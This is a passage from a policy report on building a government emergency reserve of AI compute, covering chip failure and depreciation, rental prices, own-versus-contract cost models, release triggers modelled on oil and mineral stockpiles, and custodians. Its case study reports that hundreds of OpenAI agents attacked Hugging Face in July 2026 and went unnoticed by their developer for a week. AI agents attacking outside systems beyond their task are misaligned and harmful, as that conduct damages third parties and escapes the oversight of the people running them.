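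A reserve could keep its chips for longer than the headline trends suggest if they do work that a small model can handle, such as sorting login records. The strongest reason to replace the chips is that the newest models don't fit in their memory. Replacing them in the same building may not get cheaper, because each generation does more but also costs more per megawatt. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* cites Foxconn, a server maker, for its figure on Nvidia's next generation.

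### How often chips fail

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), Cui, Ranjan and colleagues studied two and a half years of error records from Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia chips. Each server was available 99.5 per cent of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day. They project that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more capacity to cover failures. On that projection, a government would have to own 10,500 to 12,000 accelerators to guarantee 10,000 working ones, which would add $10 million to $40 million a year to its costs.

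*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a peak of 56.6 hours between failures in a cluster of 3,000 GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have a failure every 17 hours, or about 42 in a month-long emergency. If thousands of copies of a model are searching code independently, each failure interrupts only one or a few of them, whereas a training run on the whole cluster would have to restart from its last save.

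According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many faults needing the supplier's help. A reserve therefore needs spare parts and a repair contract as well as spare chips. Newer chips aren't always more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that the H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100. This is a reason to replace a reserve in stages, so that it never depends entirely on newly installed machines.

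### How long chips keep their value

How long chips last is also disputed in company accounting. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* recounts that in 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, which makes profits look higher. In Epoch AI's model, the reserve costs $271 million a year if the computing hardware lasts three years and $146 million if it lasts seven, a difference of ten times the electricity bill.

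ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes a three-year life for data-centre GPUs, because they often last no longer. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) is more optimistic, because owners can move old chips to less demanding work. Second-hand prices give some support to both views. *DumpsterCluster* found that by March 2026 an A100 sold for $1,900, a fall of 84 per cent in almost six years. It had kept 16 per cent of its original price, whereas spreading that price evenly over six years would have left about 3 per cent. But the V100, which is two years older, had lost 99.4 per cent of its value and sold for $60.

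GPU rents in 2026 mostly favoured owners. In October, Andreessen Horowitz calculated that every GPU it tracked rented for 9 to 143 per cent more than would be expected from an even six-year decline, Asianet Newsable reported. The exact difference is hard to establish because even the H100, on sale since 2022, has no single rental price. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, gives the rate from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares transaction prices with advertised ones, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* lists Amazon's charges.

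| Price of an H100 for an hour | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| Ornn, 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | 정 |
| Index of actual deals, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | EconoTimes |
| Amazon Web Services, on demand | $6.88 | IntuitionLabs |

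정 attributes the demand for H100s to companies that can't get enough of the newer chips. If so, H100s could lose value quickly once new factories open. The shortage hasn't raised the price of every older chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the advertised prices of 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the price of chips launched from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, and the price of older ones fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

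A shortage of chips is a reason to keep old ones running. CNAS reports that Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centres because it can't buy enough servers. A reserve could also keep older chips for routine work, but it shouldn't count on selling them for much afterwards. Replacing a fifth of the hardware each year would ensure that the reserve always had some recent chips. This would cost about $125 million a year at current prices, which the yearly bill already includes.

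### Owning or contracting

Whether a government should own its reserve or contract for it depends on the following quantities, with values for 10,000 accelerators:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Yearly cost of owning | $200 million |
| *W* | Yearly value of peacetime work on the machines | $146 million |
| *R* | Yearly retainer paid to a provider | $40 million |
| *U* | Price of emergency use, for one month | $49 million |
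| *L* | Loss if the capacity fails to arrive | $1 billion |
| *q_o* | Chance that owned capacity fails to arrive | 5 per cent |
| *q_c* | Chance that contracted capacity fails to arrive | 20 per cent |
| *p* | Yearly chance of an emergency | Varies |

Owning costs *H* − *W* a year, plus the expected loss from failure, *p* × *q_o* × *L*. Contracting costs the retainer, plus the chance of an emergency times the price of use and the expected loss. Owning is therefore cheaper when

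*H* − *W* + *p q_o L* < *R* + *p*(*U* + *q_c L*)

To estimate *W*, suppose the machines are busy 71 per cent of the time, which gives 62 million chip-hours of work a year. At $2.35 each, the March price of a one-year H100 contract, the work is worth $146 million. Newer chips rent for much more. The B200 was $6.75 an hour in September, according to 정. But research jobs that an emergency can interrupt are worth less than guaranteed time.

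No public price for an emergency retainer seems to exist, so *R* is 20 per cent of the yearly cost of owning, the proportion that the 2021 blueprint used for extra capacity. *U* is the cost of 7.2 million B200 chip-hours at the September price. *L* is assumed to be four times the minimum that NotPetya cost Maersk. It should include only losses that the compute would have prevented. The two failure rates are also assumptions.

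With these values, the yearly cost in millions of dollars is:

| Yearly chance of an emergency | Owning | Contract that fails 5 per cent of the time | Contract that fails 20 per cent of the time | Contract that fails 50 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 55 | 41 | 42 | 45 |
| 10 per cent | 59 | 50 | 65 | 95 |
| 30 per cent | 69 | 70 | 115 | 205 |

If emergencies are very rare, contracting is cheaper however unreliable the provider is. If a contract fails 20 per cent of the time, owning becomes cheaper once the yearly chance of an emergency exceeds 7 per cent, or about one emergency every 14 years. That threshold rises to 29 per cent if the contract is as reliable as ownership, and falls to 3 per cent if the contract fails half the time. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an emergency with any confidence, but a government can estimate a provider's reliability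 by calling up its machines in unannounced drills.

The value of peacetime work matters even more. If it rises by only 22 cents an hour, to $2.57, owning costs no more than the retainer even if an emergency never happens. If it falls to $1.06, the price Sarı gives for the oldest chips, owning is justified only if the yearly chance of an emergency is at least about 47 per cent. That threshold rises to about 74 per cent if the machines stand idle, even if they use no electricity. The life of the hardware has a similar effect. If it lasts three years, the threshold is 43 per cent, and if it lasts seven, owning is cheaper at any risk.

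A government that buys chips in 2026 is betting that chip rents will stay high or that its own researchers have plenty of valuable work for the machines. High rents would also raise the price of a contract to reserve a provider's chips, because the provider would want a larger retainer if it could earn more from other customers. If rents fell, a government could negotiate a cheaper contract, but one that had bought chips would own hardware worth less.

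The price of emergency use matters less. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s from Amazon. At that price, *U* doubles to $101 million, but the threshold falls only from 7 to 6 per cent. If the loss *L* were much larger, at $10 billion, owning would be cheaper even if an emergency came only once a century.

### Whether a reserve would raise prices for others

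Buying 10,000 accelerators would barely affect the world market. *DumpsterCluster* reports that Nvidia shipped over 3 million GPUs to data centres in 2023, so the reserve would equal about a third of 1 per cent of that year's shipments. It would cost less than 3 per cent of the $32 billion that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives as the cost of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

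The Pentagon's request is much larger. At Epoch AI's typical prices, $29.5 billion of hardware would amount to about 470,000 accelerators. CNAS calls chip allocation in a shortage zero-sum, so an order of that size could raise prices noticeably unless the department spread it over several years.

How a government buys chips also affects their price. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had sold out. A government that tried to rent 10,000 at short notice would bid against small companies, hospitals and security firms, some of them defenders themselves. SemiAnalysis also argues that AI tools are worth so much more than they cost that rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. If so, removing even a few chips from the market could raise prices sharply. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market, because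 it helps AI companies find chips to rent and sells data on rental prices, but its account fits the long waits that other buyers report.

Small buyers would suffer most from a price rise. The New Indian Express article *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the price of one Nvidia workstation chip rose from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000. It adds that large companies can protect themselves with long-term agreements, which smaller companies may lack the bargaining power to get.

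A government could limit the effect of its purchases on other buyers by ordering from future production. It could also give the machines to researchers who currently rent elsewhere, which would free the capacity they rent now. A contract for access to compute in an emergency would add little to demand until one occurred. Hardware would be cheapest during the next glut, but an emergency might come first.

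### Donated credits

Technology companies have offered the US government a lot of free compute. In October 2026 National Compute planned to give the Trump administration $100 million in credits, according to Politico's sources, as Antena 3 reported. At September's B200 price, the credits would pay for 10,000 accelerators for about two months, enough for two of the emergencies in the example.

The credits are for the Genesis Mission's scientific research, not for defence. The company's separate Grid Defense programme is for agencies to test AI models before deciding whether to use them. Each public-sector user gets $100 in credits, enough for about 15 hours on one B200.

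It is also unclear whether the $100 million arrived as planned. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists the pledges that the White House announced on 8 October. The list doesn't name National Compute, but it includes $100 million from an organisation called AMP, which may be the same gift.

The other pledges are no easier to use in a crisis. Amazon's $50 million is spread over three years, and researchers must submit proposals to get a share. The Vanguard USA reports that the White House didn't say how it would divide the $2.4 billion in credits and tools among agencies. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) gave an earlier total of more than $800 million, which also counted expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. Neither total shows how many accelerators defenders could use immediately.

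A holder of credits might still have to wait for a machine, as with OpenAI's credits for water utilities. Credits also buy less when prices rise. B200 rents rose 120 per cent between January and October, according to Asianet Newsable, so a fixed sum would have bought less than half as much B200 time in October as in January.

In the formula, a donated credit has no retainer and no price for use, but a high chance of failure. If that chance were 80 per cent and the yearly risk of an emergency were 1 per cent, credits would cost an expected $8 million a year, much less than a contract. At a yearly risk of 10 per cent, they would cost $80 million, compared with $65 million for a paid contract that fails 20 per cent of the time. Donors could make their credits far more useful by promising chip-hours with priority over other customers. That would make the gift a contracted reserve with no retainer,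 and it would cost the donor much more.

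## Who may release the reserve and on what evidence

The cost comparison assumed that someone would release the reserve as soon as an emergency began, but few of the proposals specify who. Oil reserves, by contrast, have had release rules for about 50 years, and governments drew heavily on those reserves in 2026.

### Four kinds of trigger

The most formal trigger is an emergency declaration by a president or minister, which opens the reserve and makes clear who is responsible. Declarations tend to come late, because leaders want to be certain and don't want to cause panic. They can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. The transformer-sharing scheme STEP, for example, requires a terrorist motive. Leaders are also slow to end emergencies. The one that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later.

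With a measured threshold, officials don't have to debate whether to release the reserve. They might decide in advance that it opens when 50 hospitals report the same malware within a day. But it would stay closed if only 49 did, and an attacker who knows the number can stay below it. Officials also need access to the figures, and most of the figures for a threshold on automated AI research belong to AI companies.

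A qualified defender could instead request compute directly, as scientists did with SPRUCE's emergency codes. This is the fastest trigger, but it only works if the defender knows about the attack. Defenders who pay nothing may also ask too often, and attackers could make requests with a stolen login.

The last option is to leave the decision to an official's discretion. An official can respond to an emergency that no rule covers, but may hesitate or release the reserve for political reasons. In the first week of the 2026 war with Iran, President Trump and his cabinet insisted that there was no need to release oil. He reversed course on 11 March after advisers persuaded him, according to Kupperberg's *Of Excursions And Exchanges* (2026).

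### How the United States releases oil

Releases from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve are mainly at the president's discretion, within limits. Under the U.S. Code's *Drawdown and sale of petroleum products* (2023), the Energy Department can sell oil in an emergency only if the president finds that a "severe energy supply interruption" or the country's international obligations require it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Statutory Authority for an SPR Drawdown* defines such an interruption as a national shortage that the president determines is, or is likely to be, significant in scope and duration, and that may do major harm to national safety or the economy. The shortage must also result from an interruption in supply, sabotage or an act of God.

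A U.S. president can quickly authorise the release of oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (SPR). Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005, and President Bush issued his finding on 2 September, according to the Department of Energy's *History of SPR Releases*.

Other routes have different tests and limits:

| Route | Who decides | Main condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency sale | President | A severe supply interruption or an international obligation | No fixed amount |
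| Smaller sale | President, with findings from the energy and defence secretaries | An actual or likely shortage of significant scope or duration | 30 million barrels and 60 days, and the reserve must keep at least 252.4 million barrels |
| Exchange | Energy secretary | The borrower returns the oil with extra barrels | Set in each contract |
| Test sale or exchange | Energy secretary | A need to evaluate the procedures | 5 million barrels |
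| Mandated sale | Congress | A law ordering the sale | Set in that law |

The smaller sale is a good model for compute because it pairs a lower standard of evidence with a smaller release. But Congress can weaken the sale's safeguards. Between 2016 and 2021 it lowered the minimum stock in four steps, from 500 million barrels to 252.4 million.

Exchanges are a way around the limits on smaller sales. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) describes them as loans the energy secretary can make, separately from the releases the president orders. The United States structured its 172-million-barrel release in 2026 as an exchange, although it was almost six times the cap on a smaller sale. Because every release of compute is a loan, a law that restricted sales but left loans to an official would hardly restrict a compute reserve.

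### The 7 per cent rule

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates the emergency oil stocks of 32 countries, originally used a numerical threshold for emergency action. Its founding treaty of 1974 provided for emergency measures if the members lost, or could expect to lose, at least 7 per cent of their normal oil supply. Each country would then cut its consumption, and the members would share the remaining oil. The agency's staff would determine whether the threshold had been met, and the measures would follow unless a special majority of members voted against them.

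The rule was meant to prevent arguments in a crisis, but it failed its first big test. According to a pamphlet by the IEA (2012), the Iranian revolution cut world supply by as much as 5.6 million barrels a day, the largest loss on its list. But the members' combined shortfall stayed below 7 per cent because other producers pumped more. Oil prices more than doubled as buyers rushed to build up stocks, but the threshold measured only the shortfall in supply.

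In July 1984, according to an IEA factsheet, the members adopted a more flexible procedure that can apply even if a disruption is too small for the treaty's emergency measures. The agency's staff estimate how much oil the market has lost, how much commercial stock is available and how much more other producers could pump. They then consult the members, who decide together whether to act. According to the 2012 pamphlet, this could take as little as 24 hours. The IEA now expects it to take a couple of days, according to its *Oil security and emergency response*, which lists six joint releases, in 1991, 2005, 2011, 2022 (twice) and 2026.

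The agency gave up some certainty to gain flexibility. Its experience is a reason not to rely on one number for AI emergencies, which are much newer than oil shortages and harder to measure. A threshold could still be useful for triggering an alert that an official has to answer within hours.

### What the 2026 releases did

The war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz within days. On 11 March, 11 days into the war, the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil, the most in the agency's history. The first American oil moved nine days later, on 20 March, faster than the 13 days' notice for which the US reserve must be ready. A provider could hand over compute in hours, so the decision to release it would probably account for nearly all the delay.

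Delivery was slow after that. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026) gave an estimate of about 120 days. By 12 May, 62 days after the announcement, only about 35 million barrels had reached the market. Companies had also turned down much of the oil, taking 45.2 million of the first 86 million barrels offered and 53.3 million of the 92.5 million that the department offered on 30 April, according to Kupperberg. Compute could also go unused if defenders had no software ready to run on it.

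Other countries were slow too. In September, US officials complained that some European countries had released only a "fraction" of what they had pledged (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US to withdraw more oil from emergency stockpile*). On 7 October the IEA agreed to speed up the remaining releases, which it said could bring about 100 million barrels to market. Analysts and some governments doubted that all of this was new oil (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). The president had threatened to ban US diesel exports unless other countries supplied more, so a pledge might not be enough to make members of a shared pool deliver.

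The releases probably reduced the damage, but nobody can say by how much. Kupperberg puts the supply lost from the Persian Gulf at 11 to 16 million barrels a day, so 400 million barrels would replace 25 to 36 days of it. Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982* credits the US releases with helping to soften the impact. Petrol peaked at $4.56 a gallon, below the 2022 record of more than $5, though other things also affect the price.

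Releases cut the reserve from about 415 million barrels in March to 270.5 million by late 2026, and analysts expected it to fall to about 240 million. That would be below the legal minimum for a smaller sale, so the president would be unable to order one until companies returned some of the oil. One analyst told Scripps News that there was "very little room to respond to another crisis".

### The charge of price politics

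Critics say that presidents use the US oil reserve to keep petrol cheap for voters. The IEA says that its system is "not a tool for price intervention", and its 2012 pamphlet says that prices don't trigger a joint release. Yet when the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, announced the 2026 release, he said that IEA members had agreed to "President Trump's request to lower energy prices". *US to release 172 million barrels of oil from strategic reserve* (Bikales and Anchondo, 2026) called the release the administration's boldest attempt yet to bring oil prices down.

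Under one of the tests for an emergency in American law, a severe price rise counts as evidence, but there must also be a significant reduction in supply and probable harm to the national economy. GAO adds that the United States now exports more petroleum than it imports, so a foreign disruption is more likely to raise its prices than to cause a shortage. The 2026 release would be easy to defend on supply grounds, whatever the president's motives, because the loss was the largest in the oil market's history.

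The 2022 case is less clear. The Biden administration released 180 million barrels after Russia invaded Ukraine. Bob McNally, a consultant quoted by Scripps News, thinks this was too much, because the war disrupted supply less than feared. His criticism depends partly on hindsight. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Oil Releases* (2022) reports that the administration was also selling oil that Congress had told it to sell and lending some to companies. This made it harder to see how much oil was for the emergency.

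McNally's other complaint, that both parties sold oil just to raise money, is much stronger. GAO found that Congress had ordered the sale of nearly 170 million barrels over the years, almost as much as the 2022 emergency release. Officials in charge of a compute reserve would face a similar temptation. They might declare an emergency to get a favoured project onto scarce chips, or give the machines to a government department that was short of its own.

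### A stricter law for minerals

The United States also stores metals and other materials that its weapons makers might be unable to buy in a war. The Strategic and Critical Materials Stock Piling Act reserves this stockpile for national defence, not for "economic or budgetary purposes". The president can release materials after determining that national defence requires it. In a declared war or national emergency, an officer chosen by the president can do so on the same grounds. Congress has since allowed the president to give similar authority to the Pentagon's head of acquisition. Whoever orders a release must promptly report it to the armed services committees of Congress.

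A price rise that hurt voters but not the armed forces would not justify a release. The petroleum reserve's rules allow a smaller sale when a shortage is merely likely to harm the economy, but the Act has no equivalent. But the Act's restrictions bind officials more than they bind Congress, which authorised the sale of most of the stockpile after the Cold War.

A compute reserve should have a broader purpose than national defence, because hospitals and laboratories should be able to use it too. But the law could follow the Act's approach by allowing emergency releases only to prevent, contain or investigate harm, and not for ordinary government work. Researchers could still use the machines between emergencies if they agreed to give them up when one began.

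### When an uncertain alarm justifies release

Officials will rarely be sure that an alarm is true. Suppose that a release costs *C* whether the alarm is true or false, and prevents a loss of *B* if it is true. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, releasing the reserve saves *pB* on average and costs *C*. The official should therefore release it when *pB* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*B*

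If *C* is $20 million and *B* is $1 billion, the official should act once the probability exceeds 2 per cent. At September's price, $20 million would rent 10,000 B200 chips for about 12 days.

*B* is only the loss that the compute would prevent, not all the damage from the attack. If a hospital network would lose $1 billion but extra compute would save it only $100 million, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A shortage of engineers or clean machines makes the reserve less valuable because the compute prevents less loss, and this also raises the standard of evidence.

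The case for early release is stronger for compute than for oil because using compute doesn't consume it. The United States has lent oil to companies and will have less to release until they return it, which they are due to do over the following year. If officials release 10,000 accelerators on Monday and discover on Tuesday that the alarm was false, they can have them all back that day, at a cost of $1.6 million for one day's rent.

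Waiting can also be expensive. Suppose an alarm has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and the loss the reserve could prevent halves each day as the attack spreads. An official who releases the reserve immediately gains $80 million on average, which is 10 per cent of the $1 billion loss it could prevent, minus the $20 million cost of release. Waiting two days to be certain avoids releasing the reserve for a false alarm, but by then it can prevent only $250 million of losses. Subtracting the cost of release leaves $230 million if the alarm is true, so the average gain falls to $23 million.

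The main argument against such a low threshold is that rent understates the harm to the people whose work stops. A drug company might miss a deadline, or a small security firm might lose the chips it was using to protect its own clients. If the true cost were $100 million, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

False alarms are also more costly if they happen repeatedly. At exactly 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 releases would be false alarms. Providers might leave the reserve and users might stop trusting it. If each false alarm did another $50 million of damage in this way, the formula would become

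*p* > (*C* + *D*)/(*B* + *D*)

where *D* is the extra damage. With these values, the threshold rises to 6.7 per cent. *D* is hard to estimate, but the air fleet's manager, who tries to avoid activation for fear of losing airlines, clearly doesn't think it is zero.

A second emergency could arise while the first defender is using the machines. The danger is smaller than with oil, because the reserve's operators can stop the first job and start the second. But the first defender would lose time and might find it difficult to restart the work. A 5 per cent chance of such a clash, at a cost of $100 million, would add $5 million to *C* and raise the original threshold only from 2 to 2.5 per cent.

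Officials have to estimate *p* themselves, because there have been too few AI emergencies to calculate it from experience. An official who wants to release the reserve can therefore choose an estimate that justifies doing so. The formula is most useful for showing that certainty is the wrong standard, and for making officials write down the numbers behind their decision.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

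Two incidents in 2026 show how the four triggers might have worked. In the first, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. METR investigated that month and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

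The second incident took much longer to come to light. It involved access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | 16 July at the earliest, if officials relied on the public disclosure | September |
| Measured threshold | 11 to 13 July, but only if someone was monitoring the agents' outside connections | June, but only if monitoring had detected the access and alerted the government |
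| Defender's request | When Hugging Face noticed the attack, on or before 16 July | September, if the government was the defender |
| Official's discretion | 16 July, or 20 July if the official needed to know that AI agents were responsible | September |

In the Hugging Face case, a defender's request would probably have been the first trigger to work. The company knew about the attack before the public did, and it could have asked for help without knowing who the attacker was. A rule that required proof of AI involvement would have delayed the release until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A threshold could in principle have worked sooner, but OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to the attack, so it probably didn't have a reliable count of them to report.

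Even the request might have come too late to stop the attack. Compute could still have helped trace what the agents had done and check hosted models for tampering, but the loss it could prevent (*B*) would have been smaller. If *B* had fallen to $50 million while *C* stayed at $20 million, an official would have needed to think the alarm at least 40 per cent likely to be true to justify releasing the whole reserve. A small release for the investigation would have been much easier to justify.

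None of the government's triggers could have worked in the Medicare case before September, because even a president with unlimited discretion can't respond to an incident he hasn't heard of. The best remedy would be a duty to report, which might require AI developers and the operators of important systems to notify the reserve within 24 hours of discovering an intrusion. In the Medicare case, this would have helped only if one of them had noticed the access. Access to one portal might not have justified a release, but officials should have had the chance to decide.

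Taken together, the two cases favour a graded system, in which defenders can get a little compute quickly and larger releases need more authority. It might look like this, again using the September price of a B200:

| Release | Who could order it | Rent | Loss it must prevent if the alarm is 10 per cent likely to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 accelerators for two days | A defender approved in advance | $162,000 | $1.6 million |
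| 2,000 accelerators for a week | An official on duty day and night | $2.3 million | $23 million |
| 10,000 accelerators for 30 days | A minister or the president | $49 million | $490 million |

Hugging Face could have used the first level on the day it noticed the attack, and the official could have decided on the second during the investigation. Neither step would have required identifying the attacker or declaring an emergency.

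### Which defenders go first

The petroleum reserve sells oil to the highest qualified bidder. This is sensible for allocating oil among refineries, but it would be a poor way to allocate compute in an emergency because a bank could outbid a hospital. American law addresses a similar problem for Hawaii, which is far from other suppliers. The state can secure a limited share of the oil at the average winning price, and its governor can ask for first preference in scheduling collection. A compute reserve could likewise set aside a share for small hospitals, local utilities and volunteer software maintainers.

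For the rest, officials could compare how much harm each chip-hour would prevent. Suppose the 2,000 hospitals in the earlier example need all 10,000 accelerators for a little over three weeks of investigations, while the maintainers of a software library need 2,000 accelerators for two days to repair the flaw that the attackers used. If the investigations would prevent $500 million of losses and the repair $100 million, the investigations would prevent about $90 of losses per chip-hour and the repair more than $1,000. The maintainers should go first, although the total at stake is smaller, and their job would delay the hospitals by less than ten hours.

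Officials should consider danger to life as well as financial loss, so a hospital whose intensive care unit is in danger should come before a company that is losing sales. They should also ask whether the applicant can use the compute immediately and whether it could get compute elsewhere. A cloud company with its own accelerators would normally go last, unless the attack had disabled them. If a large AI company caused the emergency, it should have to use its own machines first, and outside investigators should have a separate share of compute that the company can't control.

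Officials can publish most of this order of priority before an emergency, as the EU has done with the ranking factors for its Cybersecurity Reserve. They would still have to make hard choices, but applicants would know the basis for them.

### Time limits and review

A release should expire unless someone renews it. Congress took this approach to smaller oil sales, which can't continue beyond 60 days and require a monthly report on their effect. Sixty days would be far too long for most cyberattacks. An initial limit of two days would suit a small release, and an official who hadn't approved it could decide whether to extend it. Work on a pathogen might need several weeks, with a new decision each week.

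When considering an extension, the official should ignore what the release has already cost and approve another day only if it will prevent enough harm to justify $1.6 million in rent and further disruption to other users. For a search of hospital records, an extension might no longer be justified once the models have traced the intruder's route and the remaining work is to replace machines. The reserve should then return most of the accelerators and keep only enough to check for another intrusion.

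The terms also need to be clear from the start. *U.S. clarifies 172 MMbbl SPR release will be oil exchange* (Natter, 2026) reports that when Wright announced the 2026 oil release, some traders thought it was an outright sale, and the Energy Department had to explain that it was a loan. A cloud provider would want to know at least how many accelerators it had to supply, for how long, and when its customers could return.

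Review is easy to neglect after a crisis. The law requires the energy secretary to send Congress a detailed description of any test sale, which is limited to 5 million barrels, within 180 days. Yet GAO found that the Energy Department had never formally evaluated the 180-million-barrel release of 2022, even though that release had required repeated emergency repairs and delayed major construction. Officials agreed that a review would be useful but said other work had taken priority. In March 2026 the department began another release of almost the same size.

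A compute reserve should have to publish a review within a few months of each release, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The review should state how likely officials thought it was that the alarm was real, how many chip-hours defenders used, what they achieved and whose work stopped. Reviewers should also examine refused requests, or officials could improve their record by refusing difficult cases. After enough releases, reviewers could test the officials' estimates. If officials had repeatedly put the chance of a real emergency at 10 per cent and only one alarm in 50 had been real, they would need to raise their standard of evidence.

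## Who holds the reserve and how it is kept secure and ready

The custodian maintains the machines between emergencies, controls who can log in, hands over capacity when an authorised person asks for it, and keeps the records reviewers need to check each release. The custodian doesn't have to be the official who orders the release.

### Six possible custodians

| Custodian | Speed | Secrecy | Civilian defenders | Defenders abroad | Likely diversion |
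|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence or intelligence agency | Fast for its own staff | Strong | Poor access | Close allies only | Military and intelligence work |
| Civilian department | Fast if it has standing staff and signed agreements | Moderate | Good access | By agreement between governments | Ordinary government computing |
| National laboratories | Fast, because the machines run every day | Strong at the weapons laboratories | Fair, once users have accounts | Limited at secure sites | Research |
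| Cloud companies | Fastest | Enough for commercial data | Good access | Good, unless the home government objects | Paying customers |
| Independent body | Depends on its contracts | Moderate | Good access | Good, if its charter allows it | Its funders' priorities |
| International body | Slow, unless members delegate the decision | Weak | Through national authorities | Best | The needs of powerful members |

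A defence agency is good at guarding secrets but bad at sharing its computers. Outsiders can't run jobs on the Defense Department's supercomputers, so a hospital would have to send its records to the department's staff and wait. The department would also want the chips for itself in a war. In March 2026 it was fighting Iran and short of compute. If it had been holding machines for hospitals then, commanders would have had a strong case for borrowing them.

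The Department of Homeland Security is an obvious civilian custodian because its agency CISA already works with hospitals, utilities and software companies. But the department also enforces immigration law and might want to use the machines for that. Reorganisation is another risk. HHS, the US health department, moved its medical stockpile between two of its agencies in October 2018. The transfer was still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived 15 months later, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023). Communication with the states broke down when FEMA took over the response.

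For the most secure sites, IFP prefers something close to a national laboratory. The government would own the building, and a public-private partnership would run it. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, so IFP wants small prototypes first. These would run finished models but not train new ones.

An independent body, such as a nonprofit company with a government charter, could hold contracts with several providers without owning any machines. Grid Assurance does something similar with spare transformers. Such a body would have no reason to favour one AI company over another, but it couldn't order a provider to deliver, and whoever paid for it would expect some influence.

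An international body can act quickly. The International Coordinating Group, which consists of the World Health Organization, UNICEF, the Red Cross federation and Médecins Sans Frontières, controls emergency stocks of cholera and yellow fever vaccine and aims to answer requests within two days. However, governments are much more reluctant to tell each other about a break-in at a power company than about a cholera outbreak, and the reserve's chips would still be in a country whose government could block their use.

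The work is probably best divided among several bodies. A civilian department would hold the contracts, the list of approved users and the record of use. Cloud companies and laboratories would keep the machines, and one laboratory would run a small vault for model weights. The armed forces could apply to use the reserve but wouldn't control it. An international body could hold a separate share for defenders abroad, spread across providers in several countries so that no single government could switch it all off.

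### How the medical stockpile divides custody

The Strategic National Stockpile, the US store of emergency drugs and medical equipment, is a useful model because its custodian keeps goods in several ways. Some are stored around the country in ready-packed containers called "12-hour push packages". These hold a broad range of supplies for the first hours of an incident, when doctors may not know what is making people ill. More specific treatments follow later.

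The stockpile has also used vendor-managed inventory, in which a supplier stores the government's share alongside its own goods. The supplier sells the older stock to ordinary customers and replaces it, so little expires. This suits common antibiotics but not an antidote that almost nobody buys in normal times. The arrangement resembles a cloud company's promise to provide machines that its customers use every day.

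Victims of a nerve agent need treatment within minutes, so a 12-hour wait is too long. The CHEMPACK scheme puts antidotes in sealed containers close to where people might need them. *CHEMPACK Program*, published by ASPR, the HHS agency that runs the stockpile, lists 1,974 containers, mostly in hospitals and fire stations. More than 90 per cent of the population is within an hour of one.

Each host area signs an agreement and provides a secure, temperature-controlled room. The federal government owns the contents, monitors the temperature and any entry to the container day and night, and replaces drugs before they expire, according to HHS's *CHEMPACK*. But state and local officials can decide when to use the antidotes without federal permission. At one New York hospital, the people who may open a container include the county health commissioner, the pharmacy and the hospital's emergency managers,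 according to SUNY Upstate's *Chempack Fast Facts*. They may open one for a single patient.

This speed requires a lot of extra stock, because responders to an attack on one city could use only the few containers within reach. The smaller containers can each treat 454 people and the larger ones 1,000, so the whole scheme could treat between 0.9 million and 2 million.

Compute avoids that waste, because a hospital in Ohio can use accelerators in Oregon. Only the authority to start a job has to be local. Suppose 20 sites each pledge 500 accelerators. A state cyber team with prior approval could start a job on any one site's 500 for up to two days without asking anyone. This is the smallest of the three releases proposed earlier. The site would immediately record the team's name, the purpose, the number of accelerators and the end time in a central log. Central office staff could then stop a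 suspicious job or extend a useful one.

If another team asked for the same 500 accelerators, the central record would direct it to a free site. An attacker might disable the record first, so sites should also be able to start jobs when they can't reach it and send in their entries later. The first version of the record could be simple. Federal staff tracked the antidote sites on spreadsheets until May 2011, according to ORISE's *CHEMPACK Mapping Application*.

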